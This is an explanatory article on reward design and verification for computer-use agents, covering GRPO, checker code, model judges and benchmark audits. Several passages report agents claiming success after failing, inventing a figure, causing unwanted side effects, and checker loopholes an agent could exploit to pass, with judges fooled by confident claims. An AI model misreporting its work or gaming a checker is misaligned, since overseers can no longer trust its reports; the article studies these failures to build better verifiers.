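# Reward signals for computer-use agents when outcomes are delayed and noisy

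## What is the reward for a computer-use agent, and why is it late and noisy?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates ordinary software on a person's behalf. It follows plain-language instructions by reading the screen and then clicking, typing or running commands. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues) reviewed 87 papers and found the field moving from specialised agents to general language and vision models, and from reading the text behind a page to reading screenshots. The agents are now pretty good at short jobs and much worse at long ones. *Qwen-CUA* (Qwen Team and Xlang Lab, 2026) reported that its agent scored 86.2 out of 100 on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of everyday desktop tasks, but only 18.5 for full completion on OSWorld 2.0, which has much longer workflows.

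Training or evaluating a computer-use agent requires a numerical score for each attempt. In training, that score is the reward. Ideally it would measure the true outcome, the result the user or operator wants, whether or not anyone can observe it in time. Usually it measures something easier to measure instead, and is then called a proxy reward.

### The loop of screen and action

Suppose a company uses an agent to send reminders for overdue invoices. The agent starts with the instruction and a screenshot of the accounting program. Its model outputs an action, such as a left click on the "Overdue" tab. A surrounding program performs the click and returns a new screenshot, which shows a list of customers. The model then outputs the next action, and so on.

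Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, lists 17 tools for this loop, including dragging, scrolling, waiting for a page to load and zooming in on small print. Claude can also request several actions in one turn, which the surrounding program runs in order. OpenAI documents another option, which it recommends for GPT-6 Astra, where the model writes a short script so that a single call can contain a series of clicks.

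The loop stops when the model's reply contains no further action, or when the loop reaches its turn limit. The trajectory is the full record of the attempt. It consists of the instruction, the screens, the actions and, if it was logged, the model's reasoning.

### From trajectory to training update

A verifier then grades the attempt. It may be a checker, a program that inspects files, databases, pages or application state and returns pass or fail. Or it may be a judge, a language or vision-language model that reads the trajectory and rates it.

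*Anchor* (2026) describes a checker close to what the invoice company would want. Its tasks run in Odoo, a business-administration package. When the agent stops, a script checks the final state of the records against a list of rules, marks each rule as pass, fail or not applicable, and combines the results into one number, the reward. It doesn't depend on the trajectory, so an agent that wandered through every menu gets the same reward as an agent that went directly to the right menu, provided the records end up the same.

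Reinforcement learning uses rewards to update the model, making the actions in high-reward attempts more likely and those in low-reward attempts less likely. The training algorithm compares each reward with a baseline, because a reward of 1 on a task that the agent always solves provides no new information. The advantage, which is the attempt's reward minus the baseline, sets the direction and size of the update.

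Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, gets its baseline from the agent's other attempts at the same task. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematics problems, and Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *ARPO*, applied it to an agent that operates a desktop. For an attempt with reward r, the advantage is

A = (r − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

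Suppose the invoice agent tries four times, succeeds once and fails three times, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. The successful attempt lies 0.75 above it and each failure lies 0.25 below. The squares of those four distances add up to 0.75, a quarter of that is 0.1875, and its square root is the standard deviation, 0.43. The success therefore gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. (Software that divides the squares by three instead of four arrives at 0.5, and at advantages of +1.5 and −0.5. *DeepSeekMath* writes only "std".)

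The model writes its reasoning and actions in tokens, small chunks of text. For each token, GRPO compares the probability under the updated model with the probability under the model that made the attempt. It raises this ratio when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative, and a clipping rule keeps any single update from going too far. With one reward at the end, every token in a trajectory gets the same advantage. If an attempt opens the right list, picks the right customers and fails only on the last click, GRPO still makes all of its tokens less likely, including those for the correct steps.

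If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the algorithm learns nothing from the group. Worse, if all four fail but the verifier wrongly passes the first, the rewards are again 1, 0, 0, 0, and that failed attempt gets the +1.73, because the formula uses only the rewards.

### Where the invoice reward goes wrong

The invoice agent leaves three pieces of evidence. A confirmation screen immediately shows "12 reminders sent". At the end of the attempt, a checker can inspect the record of sent mail. Payment may come weeks later or not at all, depending partly on how much cash the customer has. The company sends reminders to get paid, so payment is the true outcome, and the screen and the mail record are proxies for it.

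This evidence has four defects that make it hard to use as a reward: delay, partial observation, verifier error and confounding. Fixing one may do nothing for the others, so it is useful to distinguish them rather than call them all noise.

The reward can be delayed both within an attempt and after it. Within an attempt, the agent may set the wrong date filter at step 4, but the checker doesn't fail the result until step 40, and the reward doesn't show that step 4 was the mistake. Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* reports web trajectories of up to hundreds of steps, and *Qwen-CUA* reports an average of about 219 turns per task on OSWorld 2.0. After the attempt, the wait for payment lasts weeks. A late reward may be perfectly accurate, but it arrives after the training run has moved on, so the run would need an earlier measurement as a substitute.

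With partial observation, evidence of the outcome exists but the verifier can't see it. A confirmation screen may look the same whether messages have been sent or are stuck in an outbox. According to *OpenComputer* (2026), many conditions for success lie in application state and never show in screenshots. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the contents of a saved file and unsaved edits as examples, and points out that identical screenshots can hide different states. The agent's own closing message is weak evidence too. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes proceeds as if an action had worked without checking, and OpenAI has its sample programs read the result off the page before they report success.

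Verifier error is a different problem, in which the verifier has the evidence it needs but misjudges it. A checker that looks for the subject line "Payment reminder" fails a good message headed "Your overdue invoice", and giving it more screenshots would not help. A judge can also pass an attempt that wrote to the wrong one of two customers named Andersson.

Confounding would remain even if the company recorded every payment correctly and on the day it was made. A confounder affects both the measured result and either what the agent did or which agent the company used. How much cash the customer has is the obvious candidate, but if it varies independently of the agent's behaviour, it only adds noise, which averages out over enough invoices.

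But suppose the agent reads each customer's payment history, then sends stern reminders to those in financial trouble and friendly ones to the rest. The customers in trouble pay less often because they have less money, so stern reminders look useless. Collecting more invoices only makes that wrong answer more precise. Measuring the agent's own effect requires a different comparison, such as one in which the company picks the tone at random.

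### How often the verifier is wrong

Two rates describe a verifier's mistakes. The false-positive rate, α, is the share of failed attempts that the verifier passes. The false-negative rate, β, is the share of successful attempts that it fails. Together they give the separation:

D = 1 − α − β.

A successful attempt passes with probability 1 − β and a failed one with probability α, and D is the gap between the two. A perfect verifier has a D of 1. A verifier that passes 30% of everything, good or bad, has α = 0.3 and β = 0.7, so D is 0 and its rewards carry no information. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, put the relation in one line (they write e₋ for α and e₊ for β):

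expected reward = α + D × true result,

where the true result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

The same verifier's passes can be wrong far more often for a weak agent than for a strong one. For example, a verifier with α = 0.2 and β = 0.1 has a D of 0.7. If a weak agent succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, the verifier passes 18 of the successes and 16 of the 80 failures, so nearly half of the rewarded attempts are failures. If a strong agent succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts, the verifier passes 72 of the successes and 4 of the 20 failures, so only about 5% of the rewarded attempts are failures.

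Some judges in use have been much worse than that. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, put α at 45% or more for the WebVoyager benchmark's judge and at 22% or more for a later one, WebJudge. The rates also depend on the operating system. Sumyk and Kosovan estimated them separately for macOS, Windows and Linux because their judge behaved differently on each.

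In these definitions, "success" must be something the verifier could in principle establish. For the invoice agent, it means that the right reminders went to the right customers. If the verifier passes a correct reminder and the customer then ignores it, the verifier has made no error, and α and β don't account for the unpaid invoice.

### Rewards for the result and for the steps

An outcome reward depends only on the end result, while a process reward depends on how well the agent carried out the steps.

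Rosset and colleagues compute an outcome reward and a process reward for every trajectory. The outcome reward is 1 if a reasonable user would consider the task done and 0 otherwise. The process reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria that are each worth points, and equals the points earned divided by the points available on the criteria that apply. The two rewards differ mainly when something in the environment blocks the agent. If the invoice agent picks the right customers and drafts the right text, but then reaches a login page and hasn't been given the password, its process reward is high and its outcome reward is 0. If it had picked the wrong customers, it would lose process points too, because that mistake was its own.

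This process reward is still one number per trajectory, whereas other work uses the term for a separate number at each step. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) assigns the outcome reward to the last step and each process reward to the step that earned it, and uses a weight to balance the two. Per-step rewards like these address the delay within an attempt, but they don't make the outcome arrive any sooner.

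### Why mathematics is easier to grade

GRPO started out in mathematics, where grading is comparatively easy as long as someone already knows the answer. A program compares the model's final number with the stored one, and the stored one never changes. (Grading the steps is harder even there: *DeepSeekMath* puts the share of wrong labels at about 20% in PRM800K, a carefully annotated set of step-by-step grades.)

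Computer-use tasks rarely have a stored answer of that kind. Much of the state is hidden, as with the outbox, and there are many valid ways to do a task. The invoice agent might filter the list, sort it by date or export it to a spreadsheet, and a verifier that compared its clicks with a model solution would reject good work. The checkers in *Qwen-CUA* check the resulting state instead, so they can credit any route that produces the right result.

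Attempts are also slow and expensive. Lu and colleagues ran 256 virtual desktops in parallel to compensate for operating system delays, and the Qwen Team had access to nearly 100,000 virtual processors. Wang and colleagues note that rerunning an agent may not produce the same end state, and when they tested verifiers, they kept only trajectories whose outcome stayed the same across six re-executions.

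Websites also change while the agent is learning to use them. Amazon AGI Lab points out that an overnight layout change can turn a correct trajectory into a misleading example. Its engineers therefore train agents in "gyms", simulated websites inside a sandbox, which also keeps a half-trained agent from deleting data or buying something for $5,000. Simulated sites still time out and crash, and someone then has to decide whether to count the attempt as a failure or discard it. A gym can hold a complete, readable record of the invoice agent's sent mail, but its customers are simulated too, so their payments reflect only what the designers programmed.

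## How can code check that a task was done?

A checker is ordinary code that runs before and after an agent's attempt. A set-up script puts the machine into a known starting state, with the files, database records and open windows that the task needs. The agent then acts until it stops or runs out of steps. Finally, the checker reads the parts of the machine that should have changed and tests them against a condition the task's author wrote in advance.

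Benchmarks differ mainly in what their code checks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma et al., 2026) compares five of them. OSWorld checks the final state of a virtual machine. One function (a "getter") fetches a file or setting, and another (a "metric") compares it with the expected value. WorkArena checks records in ServiceNow, a platform for office administration. WebArena checks the agent's written answer, the page address and the page contents, and VisualWebArena adds visual evidence. AssistantBench sends agents onto the open web and only compares their answer with a stored one.

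The checkers in *OpenComputer* read each program's state by whichever route is most reliable: a browser's debugging interface, the small databases in which many programs keep their settings, LibreOffice's programming interface, or the saved file itself. Because a checker can miss unsaved work, OpenComputer's test program tries to save the document before checking it. This is fair to an agent that did everything except save, but the check then doesn't show whether the agent would have saved the document itself.

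### A checker for the invoice task

Suppose the set-up script fills the accounting program with 40 customers, 12 of whom have one overdue invoice each, and empties the record of a test mail server. The checker could be this short:

```python
# Before the agent starts
expected = [(inv.email, inv.number) for inv in invoices
            if not inv.paid and inv.due < TODAY]        # 12 pairs

# After the agent stops
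sent = mail_server.sent_messages()

ok = len(sent) == len(expected) and all(
    any(m.to == email and number in m.body for m in sent)
    for email, number in expected)

reward = 1 if ok else 0
```

An attempt passes if the server sent exactly 12 messages and each overdue customer got one with the right invoice number in its text.

Suppose the agent writes 12 good reminders and attaches each invoice as a PDF. The attempt fails because the invoice numbers are in the attachments and the checker searches only the message text. Another agent sends 12 correct reminders but, with a stray click, marks one of the invoices as paid. It passes because the checker doesn't recheck the accounting records, and the company may never collect that money.

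Searching the attachments and comparing the accounting records before and after the task can fix both problems. The order of the lines in the checker's code also matters. If the checker built its list of overdue invoices at the end, an agent that marked all 12 as paid and sent nothing would pass, because both lists would be empty.

Longer checkers miss things too. *EnvOS* (2026) describes a 143-line script that checks a clinic-booking task. The script confirms, among other things, that exactly one patient record followed the change and that the agent's report matches it, but it doesn't check delivery or look for unwanted changes to other database rows.

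A checker also has to read the record itself, not the software's message about it. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, found that MedAgentBench, a benchmark built on simulated health records, does not do this. Its tool returns "executed successfully" for each write, but no code performs the write. The designers chose and documented this simplification, but the agent is not told about it, and the grader scores the request the agent sent. An agent can therefore get full marks for updating a patient's record when no record changed.

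### Generating tasks and checkers together

An expert needs hours to write one task by hand, along with its starting state and checker. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used coding agents to do this work and produced 32,112 tasks across 16 desktop applications and 94 imitation websites.

If the same agent prepares the correct solution and writes the checker, the checker tends to test whether someone followed the agent's own procedure. CUA-Gym therefore splits the job. A Generator writes two scripts, one that creates the starting state and one that creates a finished state, and runs them on separate virtual machines. A Discriminator writes the checker. It can read the task and inspect the state of both machines, but it has no access to the Generator's scripts. A third agent, the Orchestrator, runs the two for up to five rounds and accepts a task only when five conditions hold:

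- the script for the starting state runs without error;
- the script for the finished state runs without error;
- the checker gives the finished state exactly 1;
- the checker gives the starting state exactly 0;
- the checker contains no forbidden shortcut, such as a success value written directly into the code or points for a file merely existing.

CUA-Gym then filtered the tasks in two steps. First, a panel of language models voted on each task, which removed about 3,100. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted the remaining tasks, and CUA-Gym compared the checker's scores with those of a vision-language judge. This removed another 1,278 tasks, mostly ones that Claude never solved or that were too easy.

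The five conditions test the checker on an untouched state and a perfect one, while real agents mostly end up somewhere in between. One published example has a checker that goes wrong there. The task is to use the spreadsheet function TEXT to pad five employee numbers with zeros to five digits, and the checker looks for the characters 00000 in the formula. An agent that types six zeros produces six-digit numbers and still gets full marks. An agent that writes `=TEXT(A2,REPT("0",5))`, and the same down the column, produces the right numbers but gets 0.3, because the five zeros never appear in its formula. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some checks may still be too loose. They also point out that a checker that examines only the final state can't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive sequence that restores the same result.

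The tasks were still good enough to train on. Two Qwen3.5 models first imitated successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then trained on 10,858 of the tasks with a reinforcement learning method related to GRPO. On OSWorld-Verified, the smaller model rose from 54.5% to 62.1% and the larger from 62.2% to 72.6%. Imitation doesn't explain the smaller model's gain, since that model scored only about 53% when reinforcement learning began. Gains were smaller on WebArena, whose sites weren't used in training. The smaller model rose from 40.8% to 44.5% and the larger from 54.0% to 56.0%. The largest runs used a single random seed each, so it's unclear how much these scores would change if the runs were repeated.

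*OpenComputer* starts from the application instead of the task. For each of 33 desktop programs, a coding agent lists the kinds of state that code can inspect, writes a command to read each one, and tests the commands against the running program. Another stage proposes tasks that a user might want, without using the list of commands, so that the tasks aren't limited to what is easy to check. If no existing command can read a task's result but the program exposes it, the pipeline adds one that can. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks with about seven checks each, and the reward is the share of checks that pass.

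The pipeline also tests its checkers on the results of real agents' attempts. An agent attempts some easy tasks, a language model grades the recordings, and the pipeline investigates any disagreement between that grade and the checker. The two disagreed on 159 of 450 attempts. The checker was wrong in 76 of those cases, and the pipeline repaired 68 of them. On a separate set of 120 tasks graded by people, agreement between the checkers and the human grades rose from 85.2% to 94.1%. This comparison is stronger evidence, because the procedure can't find mistakes that the checker and the language model share.

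OpenComputer reports evaluation results but no training run. GPT-5.4, the best agent tested, fully completed 68.3% of the tasks, although it passed 88.4% of the checks on average. Some open models did far worse than their earlier scores suggest. GUI-OWL-1.5-8B, for example, has a reported score of 52.3% on OSWorld-Verified but completed 5.7% of the tasks here. The paper attributes such drops to weak generalisation, but harder tasks could also explain them.

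### How often is a "fail" wrong?

Dong and colleagues checked the verdicts of established benchmarks in July 2026. They took 150 public trajectories from different agents that had received a score of zero, 57 from OSWorld and 93 from the four web benchmarks. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model each labelled every trajectory without seeing the other's labels. Two groups of people then independently reviewed all 74 trajectories on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed. Only the two models labelled the other 46.

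They found that 15.3% of the fail verdicts were wrong, with a 95% Wilson confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. In 10.7% of cases, the agent had done the task and the checker rejected it. In another 4.7%, the task was broken, so no agent could have passed. Another 3.3% remained unclear. The table gives the counts by benchmark, with a Wilson interval for each in the last column.

| Benchmark | Fails audited | Correct work rejected | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts | 95% interval |
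|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% | 10–29% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% | 10–42% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% | 5–32% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0–14% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% | 10–42% |

There are too few trajectories per benchmark for the ranking to mean much. WorkArena showed no errors, but its true error rate could still be more than one in ten. The kinds of error are more informative. WebArena's text matching rejected acceptable answers, such as a correct list of five book recommendations. OSWorld's checkers missed valid alternative solutions, and one of its tasks asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that has no battery. AssistantBench's failures came from the live web, where agents ran into CAPTCHAs and search engines that didn't work.

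The labels are also uncertain, and the intervals don't reflect this. On the 104 trajectories that all four annotators reviewed, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% using one model's labels to 20.2% using one human group's labels. These trajectories were deliberately chosen as difficult cases, but the range suggests that it is sometimes hard to tell whether the agent did the task, even with the whole recording.

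The audit examined only fails, so it provides no estimate of the false-positive rate α. The 10.7% is the share of those fails that were wrong, which differs from the false-negative rate β, the share of all successes that the checker fails. Calculating β requires the total number of successes, so the same 10.7% could come from a good checker or a rather bad one. Suppose a checker grades 400 attempts, all its passes are correct, and 10.7% of its fails are wrong. If it fails 100 attempts, it rejects about 11 of 311 successes, and β is 3.5%. If it fails 300, it rejects about 32 of 132 successes, and β is 24%.

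The nearest evidence on passes comes from agents that call software functions directly instead of using a screen. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 496 attempts on four benchmarks for such agents, and the experts disputed 92 of the official labels (18.5%). They disputed 51 of 312 labels (16%) on BFCL and τ²-Bench, which grade mainly with code, and 41 of 184 (22%) on the other two, which use language models as judges. The tasks and some of the agents differed, so these rates aren't a fair comparison of code and language-model judges.

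The checkers failed some correct attempts and passed some incorrect ones. Vaghasiya and colleagues give a full count only for τ²-Bench, where eight of the 11 disputed labels were wrong fails and three were wrong passes. In one wrong fail, a user cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the remaining flights would cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the checker searched the reply for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In one wrong pass, a user wanted to return two orders, but the agent only transferred the user to a human. The attempt passed because the database didn't change and the checker's expected result was no change.

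Three wrong passes are too few to estimate a rate, and results from function calls may not apply to clicks. But the three passes do show that we can't assume a grader has a low false-positive rate just because it is code. If anything, trainers should worry more about passing an agent that did nothing than about rejecting good work, though how much each error harms training depends on the algorithm.

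### When code is worth the trouble

Code is most useful for checking results that are hard or impossible to see on screen. In one of *OpenComputer*'s examples, an agent types "alpha beta" into a single spreadsheet cell when the task calls for two adjacent cells. The screenshot looks about right, but a checker that reads the workbook finds the mistake. On the 120 tasks graded by people, *OpenComputer*'s checkers agreed with the human verdict 113 times, while a language-model judge with the same checklist agreed 95 times. The checkers had already been through the repair process before this comparison.

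Code also takes little time to run, and training needs a lot of grades. The CUA-Gym runs used 16 attempts at each of 128 tasks per update, for 1,000 updates, or about two million graded attempts. The experts in the tool-calling audit needed almost 11 minutes per attempt. At that speed, grading one such run by hand would take roughly 370,000 hours.

A code checker gives the same final state the same verdict every time, which makes it easy to debug. OpenComputer, for example, can rerun a repaired checker on a stored final state to test whether the verdict changes. But a checker also repeats its mistakes, so if it wrongly rejects reminders with PDF attachments, it does so in every attempt, and averaging over more attempts doesn't help.

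Checkers also need upkeep, because the software they inspect changes. In one OpenComputer task, an agent correctly tagged three photographs in darktable, a photo-editing program, but the checker marked four of the ten criteria as failed. It looked for the tags in a database file where darktable no longer kept them, and counted the resulting error as the agent's failure. A software update can therefore lower an agent's reward even when its behaviour hasn't changed. Using fixed software versions and imitation websites avoids this, but the agent then trains on software that differs from what people use. CUA-Gym's sites, for example, have no real logins, rate limits or network delays.

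Some results are hard to check with code. A program can confirm that a diagram contains two boxes and an arrow, but checking that the arrow visibly connects the right boxes may require looking at the picture. OpenComputer's pipeline generated 17 tasks with at least one criterion like this, and the benchmark leaves them out. This keeps its scores reproducible, but the 94% agreement with people applies only to tasks that code could check. For the rest, a person or a model has to look at the screen, and at training scale it is usually a model.

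## Can a model judge whether a task was done?

The simplest model judge gets the instruction and a screenshot of the final screen, and answers pass or fail. It needs no access to the application and no custom code, so it also works for diagrams and other results that code can't check. But the invoice agent's final screen may show only the message "12 reminders sent", and the judge would have to decide from that.

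*VeriCUA* used a last-screen judge as a baseline and compared its verdicts with those of the benchmarks' own checkers. On OSWorld, the judge passed 27.9% of failed attempts and rejected 25.0% of successful ones, which gives a separation D of 0.47. D was 0.54 on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, and 0.35 on ScienceBoard, whose tasks use scientific software. The last screen is therefore informative but leaves a lot out.

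Early judges that read more of the recording weren't very reliable either. According to Rosset and colleagues, no language-model judge had a precision (the share of its passes that are correct) above 70% on AgentRewardBench, a 2025 collection of 1,302 expert-labelled web trajectories. Human labels also depend on how strict the labeller is. An expert on the Rosset team re-examined 30 trajectories that AgentRewardBench counts as successes and rejected eight.

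### Reading the whole recording

The WebVoyager benchmark's judge gets the agent's final answer and every screenshot, or the last 30 if there are too many, but not the full list of actions. WebJudge gets the actions but not the final answer, which may be false. It extracts the key points of the task, rates each screenshot for relevance, and then judges from the most relevant ones.

Giving a judge every screenshot can make it worse. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on 123 trajectories that could each be judged from a single screenshot. The judge always saw that screenshot, along with a varying number of others from the same trajectory. As the number of images grew, the judge's precision fell from 56% to 45%, while the share of successful trajectories it passed rose slightly. Adding meaningless images of the same size did not cause this drop in precision, so the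 cause was the competing content rather than the length of the input.

That judge ran on a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and the effect may not generalize. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng et al., 2026) gave judges between one and 16 of the final screenshots, plus the text of the agent's actions and reasoning. Accuracy varied by two or three points and did not consistently rise or fall with the number of screenshots.

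### How the Universal Verifier works

Rosset and colleagues built the Universal Verifier for web tasks. It breaks the verdict into smaller questions and finds evidence for each separately.

A model first writes the rubric from the instruction alone. Earlier versions wrote the rubric and scored the trajectory in one call, and tended to produce criteria that the agent had already met. For the invoice task, a rubric might have criteria for finding the overdue customers, writing the right invoice number in each message and sending each message to the right address.

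Bad criteria cause errors that later steps can't easily repair. One task was to find a live music event on Eventbrite and then songs by its performers on Spotify. An early rubric also gave points for ticket prices and links that the user hadn't requested, so a good attempt failed with 5 points out of 9. Without those extra criteria, the same attempt got 5 out of 6 and passed.

Criteria also shouldn't punish the same mistake twice. Another task was to find which member of two boy bands had the longest last name and report his net worth. The agent lost points for picking Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, but not for then reporting Timberlake's net worth. Some criteria are conditional, such as one for the price of a window seat on a direct flight, which counts only if there is a direct flight.

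Next, a model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, and the verifier keeps the few most relevant ones per criterion. If the invoice agent opens the wrong customer's record at step 9 of 60, the verifier can still pass that screenshot to the judge, whereas a judge given only the last few screenshots would not receive it.

The verifier scores the rubric twice, first from the agent's actions alone and then with the screenshots. A disagreement between the two scores can reveal that the agent made something up. In one case, an agent visited a research abstract that reported a 2.8% improvement, then told the user it was 6.2%. When the agent's words and the screenshots conflict, the verifier relies on the screenshots.

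A blocked agent, like the invoice agent at the login page, keeps its process points only if it reports the obstacle. It loses points for inventing a fact or giving up after one try. If it gets around the obstacle and delivers the right result from another source, the attempt counts as a success on both scores.

A separate pass then checks for side effects, because no rubric can list everything that might go wrong. For example, an agent whose task was to compare two shops' shipping costs for a coolant sensor also put the sensor in the shopping cart. For the invoice agent, this pass might catch the stray click that marks an invoice as paid, if a screenshot shows it. A side effect almost always makes the outcome a failure, but it lowers the process score only in proportion to how serious it is.

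Finally, another model call judges the outcome from the user's point of view. The verifier does not penalize an agent for rounding $5.95 to $6, but it does for buying an unwanted warranty. This takes a lot of computation. A typical trajectory with 47 screenshots and three criteria needed about 65 model calls.

### Agreement with human labels

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on CUAVerifierBench, which has two sets of web trajectories, all from the agent Fara-7B. In-house experts labelled one set of 140 trajectories, and annotators working for the company Browserbase labelled the other set of 106. The table gives the error rates for outcomes and the resulting D.

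| Judge and model | In-house α | In-house β | In-house D | Browserbase α | Browserbase β | Browserbase D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.28 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.46 | 28% | 18% | 0.54 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.45 | 40% | 12% | 0.48 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.36 | 26% | 29% | 0.45 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.67 | 8% | 31% | 0.61 |

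The Universal Verifier has the lowest false-positive rate and the highest separation on both sets. It also rejects about three in ten successful attempts, so its false-positive rate is low partly because it is strict.

A judge's accuracy depends on both its design and its model. With GPT-4o as its only model, the Universal Verifier had an α of 36% and a β of 12% on the in-house set, for a D of 0.52. WebVoyager's judge had a D of only 0.31 with the same model, but the Universal Verifier's false-positive rate was still far above 1%.

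The table may make the verifier look better than it is. The verifier's designer used the in-house set to measure progress over 32 rounds of revision, so those 140 trajectories aren't a fresh test. The Browserbase annotators gave their final labels after seeing the verifier's verdict and its reasons.

The verifier did worse against their earlier, blind labels, with an α of 5% but a β of 62%. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.39 between the verifier and the blind labels, compared with 0.57 between two blind annotators. Raw agreement was roughly 80% in both comparisons. So for blind labels, the paper's claim that the verifier agrees with people as often as they agree with each other holds only for raw agreement.

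The annotators changed 34 of their outcome judgments after seeing the verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure. Some changes were clearly right. One annotator had trusted an agent's choice of the cheapest used Porsche that met the user's criteria, then learned that a cheaper one was visible in the search results. In other cases, the annotators may simply have deferred to a detailed explanation, and the experiment doesn't show how many changes were of each kind. The true β on this set is probably between 31% and 62%.

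The choice of judge can change a benchmark score by about a factor of two. Fara-7B's success rate on WebVoyager was 74.6% according to the benchmark's own judge and 37.9% according to the Universal Verifier. WebVoyager's judge is too lenient and the Universal Verifier is too strict, so the real rate is likely in between.

### Failed attempts that look successful

Sun and colleagues tested judges on a wider range of agents and software. Their OSReward benchmark has 1,019 trajectories from four families of agents on the web, Windows, Ubuntu and Android, and 43% of the trajectories are successes. Three people labelled each trajectory independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Each of 27 models then judged the trajectories using the last five screenshots and the full text of the agent's reasoning and actions.

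Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate, at 89.7%, with an α of 11.1% and a β of 8.9%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 89.5%, too small a difference to rank the three. Qwen3-VL-30B was the least accurate. It recognised almost every success but also accepted 53.7% of the failures as successes.

Most judges were lenient. Across all 27, wrong passes outnumbered wrong fails by about three to one. Every judge's most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task, and this made up two-thirds of all errors. Many of these were false successes, in which the agent fails but claims to have finished. Rewarding a false success is harmful because training then reinforces both the failure and the claim, and the agent may learn to produce more attempts that the judge wrongly passes.

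The judges seem to rely more on the agent's account than on the screenshots. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of verdicts. Changing which screenshots the judge saw moved accuracy by less than half a point and changed only 5–7% of verdicts, no more than rerunning the same judge with some randomness. These results are consistent with confident claims fooling the judges but don't prove it, because removing all the text also removes a truthful record of what the agent typed and clicked.

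OSReward-Hard is a subset of 284 difficult trajectories, mostly ones on which the human annotators had disagreed. Accuracy is a poor measure here because about 70% of the trajectories are failures, so a judge that failed every attempt would be about 70% accurate. The average judge scored 52%. Opus 4.8 scored 69.7%, but unlike a judge that fails everything, it separated good attempts from bad ones. It wrongly passed about 30% of the failures and wrongly failed about 30% of the successes, which gives a D (1 − α − β) of 0.40. Qwen3-VL-30B passed 98.5% of the failures and 98.8% of the successes, so its D was practically zero.

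Sun and colleagues chose these cases because they were hard, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. But as agents improve and make fewer obvious mistakes, more of their remaining failures may look like these.

A majority vote of the top three judges beat the best single judge by only about a point, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. For 99% of trajectories, at least one judge in the pool was right, but voting doesn't identify which one.

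### The price of a verdict

Good judges are expensive at training scale. Sun and colleagues estimate that the 51,200 verdicts in a modest training run would cost about $4,000 with Opus 4.8 or $2,300 with GPT-5.5. The largest CUA-Gym runs graded about 40 times as many attempts, which would have cost roughly $90,000 with GPT-5.5.

Sun and colleagues trained OS-Shepherd, a pair of open models with 9 and 35 billion parameters, to serve as cheaper judges. They had several strong judges rate a large collection of trajectories and kept only those on which nearly all the judges agreed. This produced about 97,000 training examples with written reasoning, without any new human labels. They first trained the models to imitate these judgments, then used GRPO to train them on false successes that the models detected on some tries and missed on others. The 9B model would judge the same 51,200 attempts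 for about $68.

The training made the model much less lenient. On the full benchmark, the 9B model's α fell from 40.1% to 14.0%, while its β rose from 1.1% to 13.4%. On the hard set, α fell from 85.9% to 42.4% and β rose from 2.3% to 33.7%, so D rose only from 0.12 to 0.24. The larger model did about as well. Filtering by agreement removes cases on which the teacher judges differ but not the mistakes they share, which may limit what a model can learn from such labels.

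### Searching for the decisive screenshot

Wan and colleagues designed SeekJudge to avoid both a crowded input and a high price. It first turns the recording into a text timeline. For each step, one model call describes what changed between the screenshots before and after the action, and another identifies what the agent clicked. For example, "click 128, 453" might become "clicked Send in the reminder window".

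A Seek agent reads this timeline and identifies what is still unclear. It picks one screenshot and sends a specific question about it to an Analyze agent, which sees only that question and that image. In the invoice task, the Seek agent might ask which of the two customers named Andersson appears in the address field. After at most eight rounds, it scores the attempt on seven scales, such as progress towards completion and the reliability of the evidence, and puts every step into one of nine classes. A small statistical model combines the seven scores into one.

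All of these roles can run on the same 9B model, which Wan and colleagues trained on the outputs of larger models. No call includes more than two screenshots. The system can finish most of the timeline before the attempt ends, because it writes while the computer is carrying out the agent's next actions. In training, this cut the added delay per round from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds.

On AgentRewardBench, SeekJudge-9B had a precision of 74.2% and recognised 79.2% of successes. The rule-based checks had a higher precision, 83.8%, but recognised only 55.9%.

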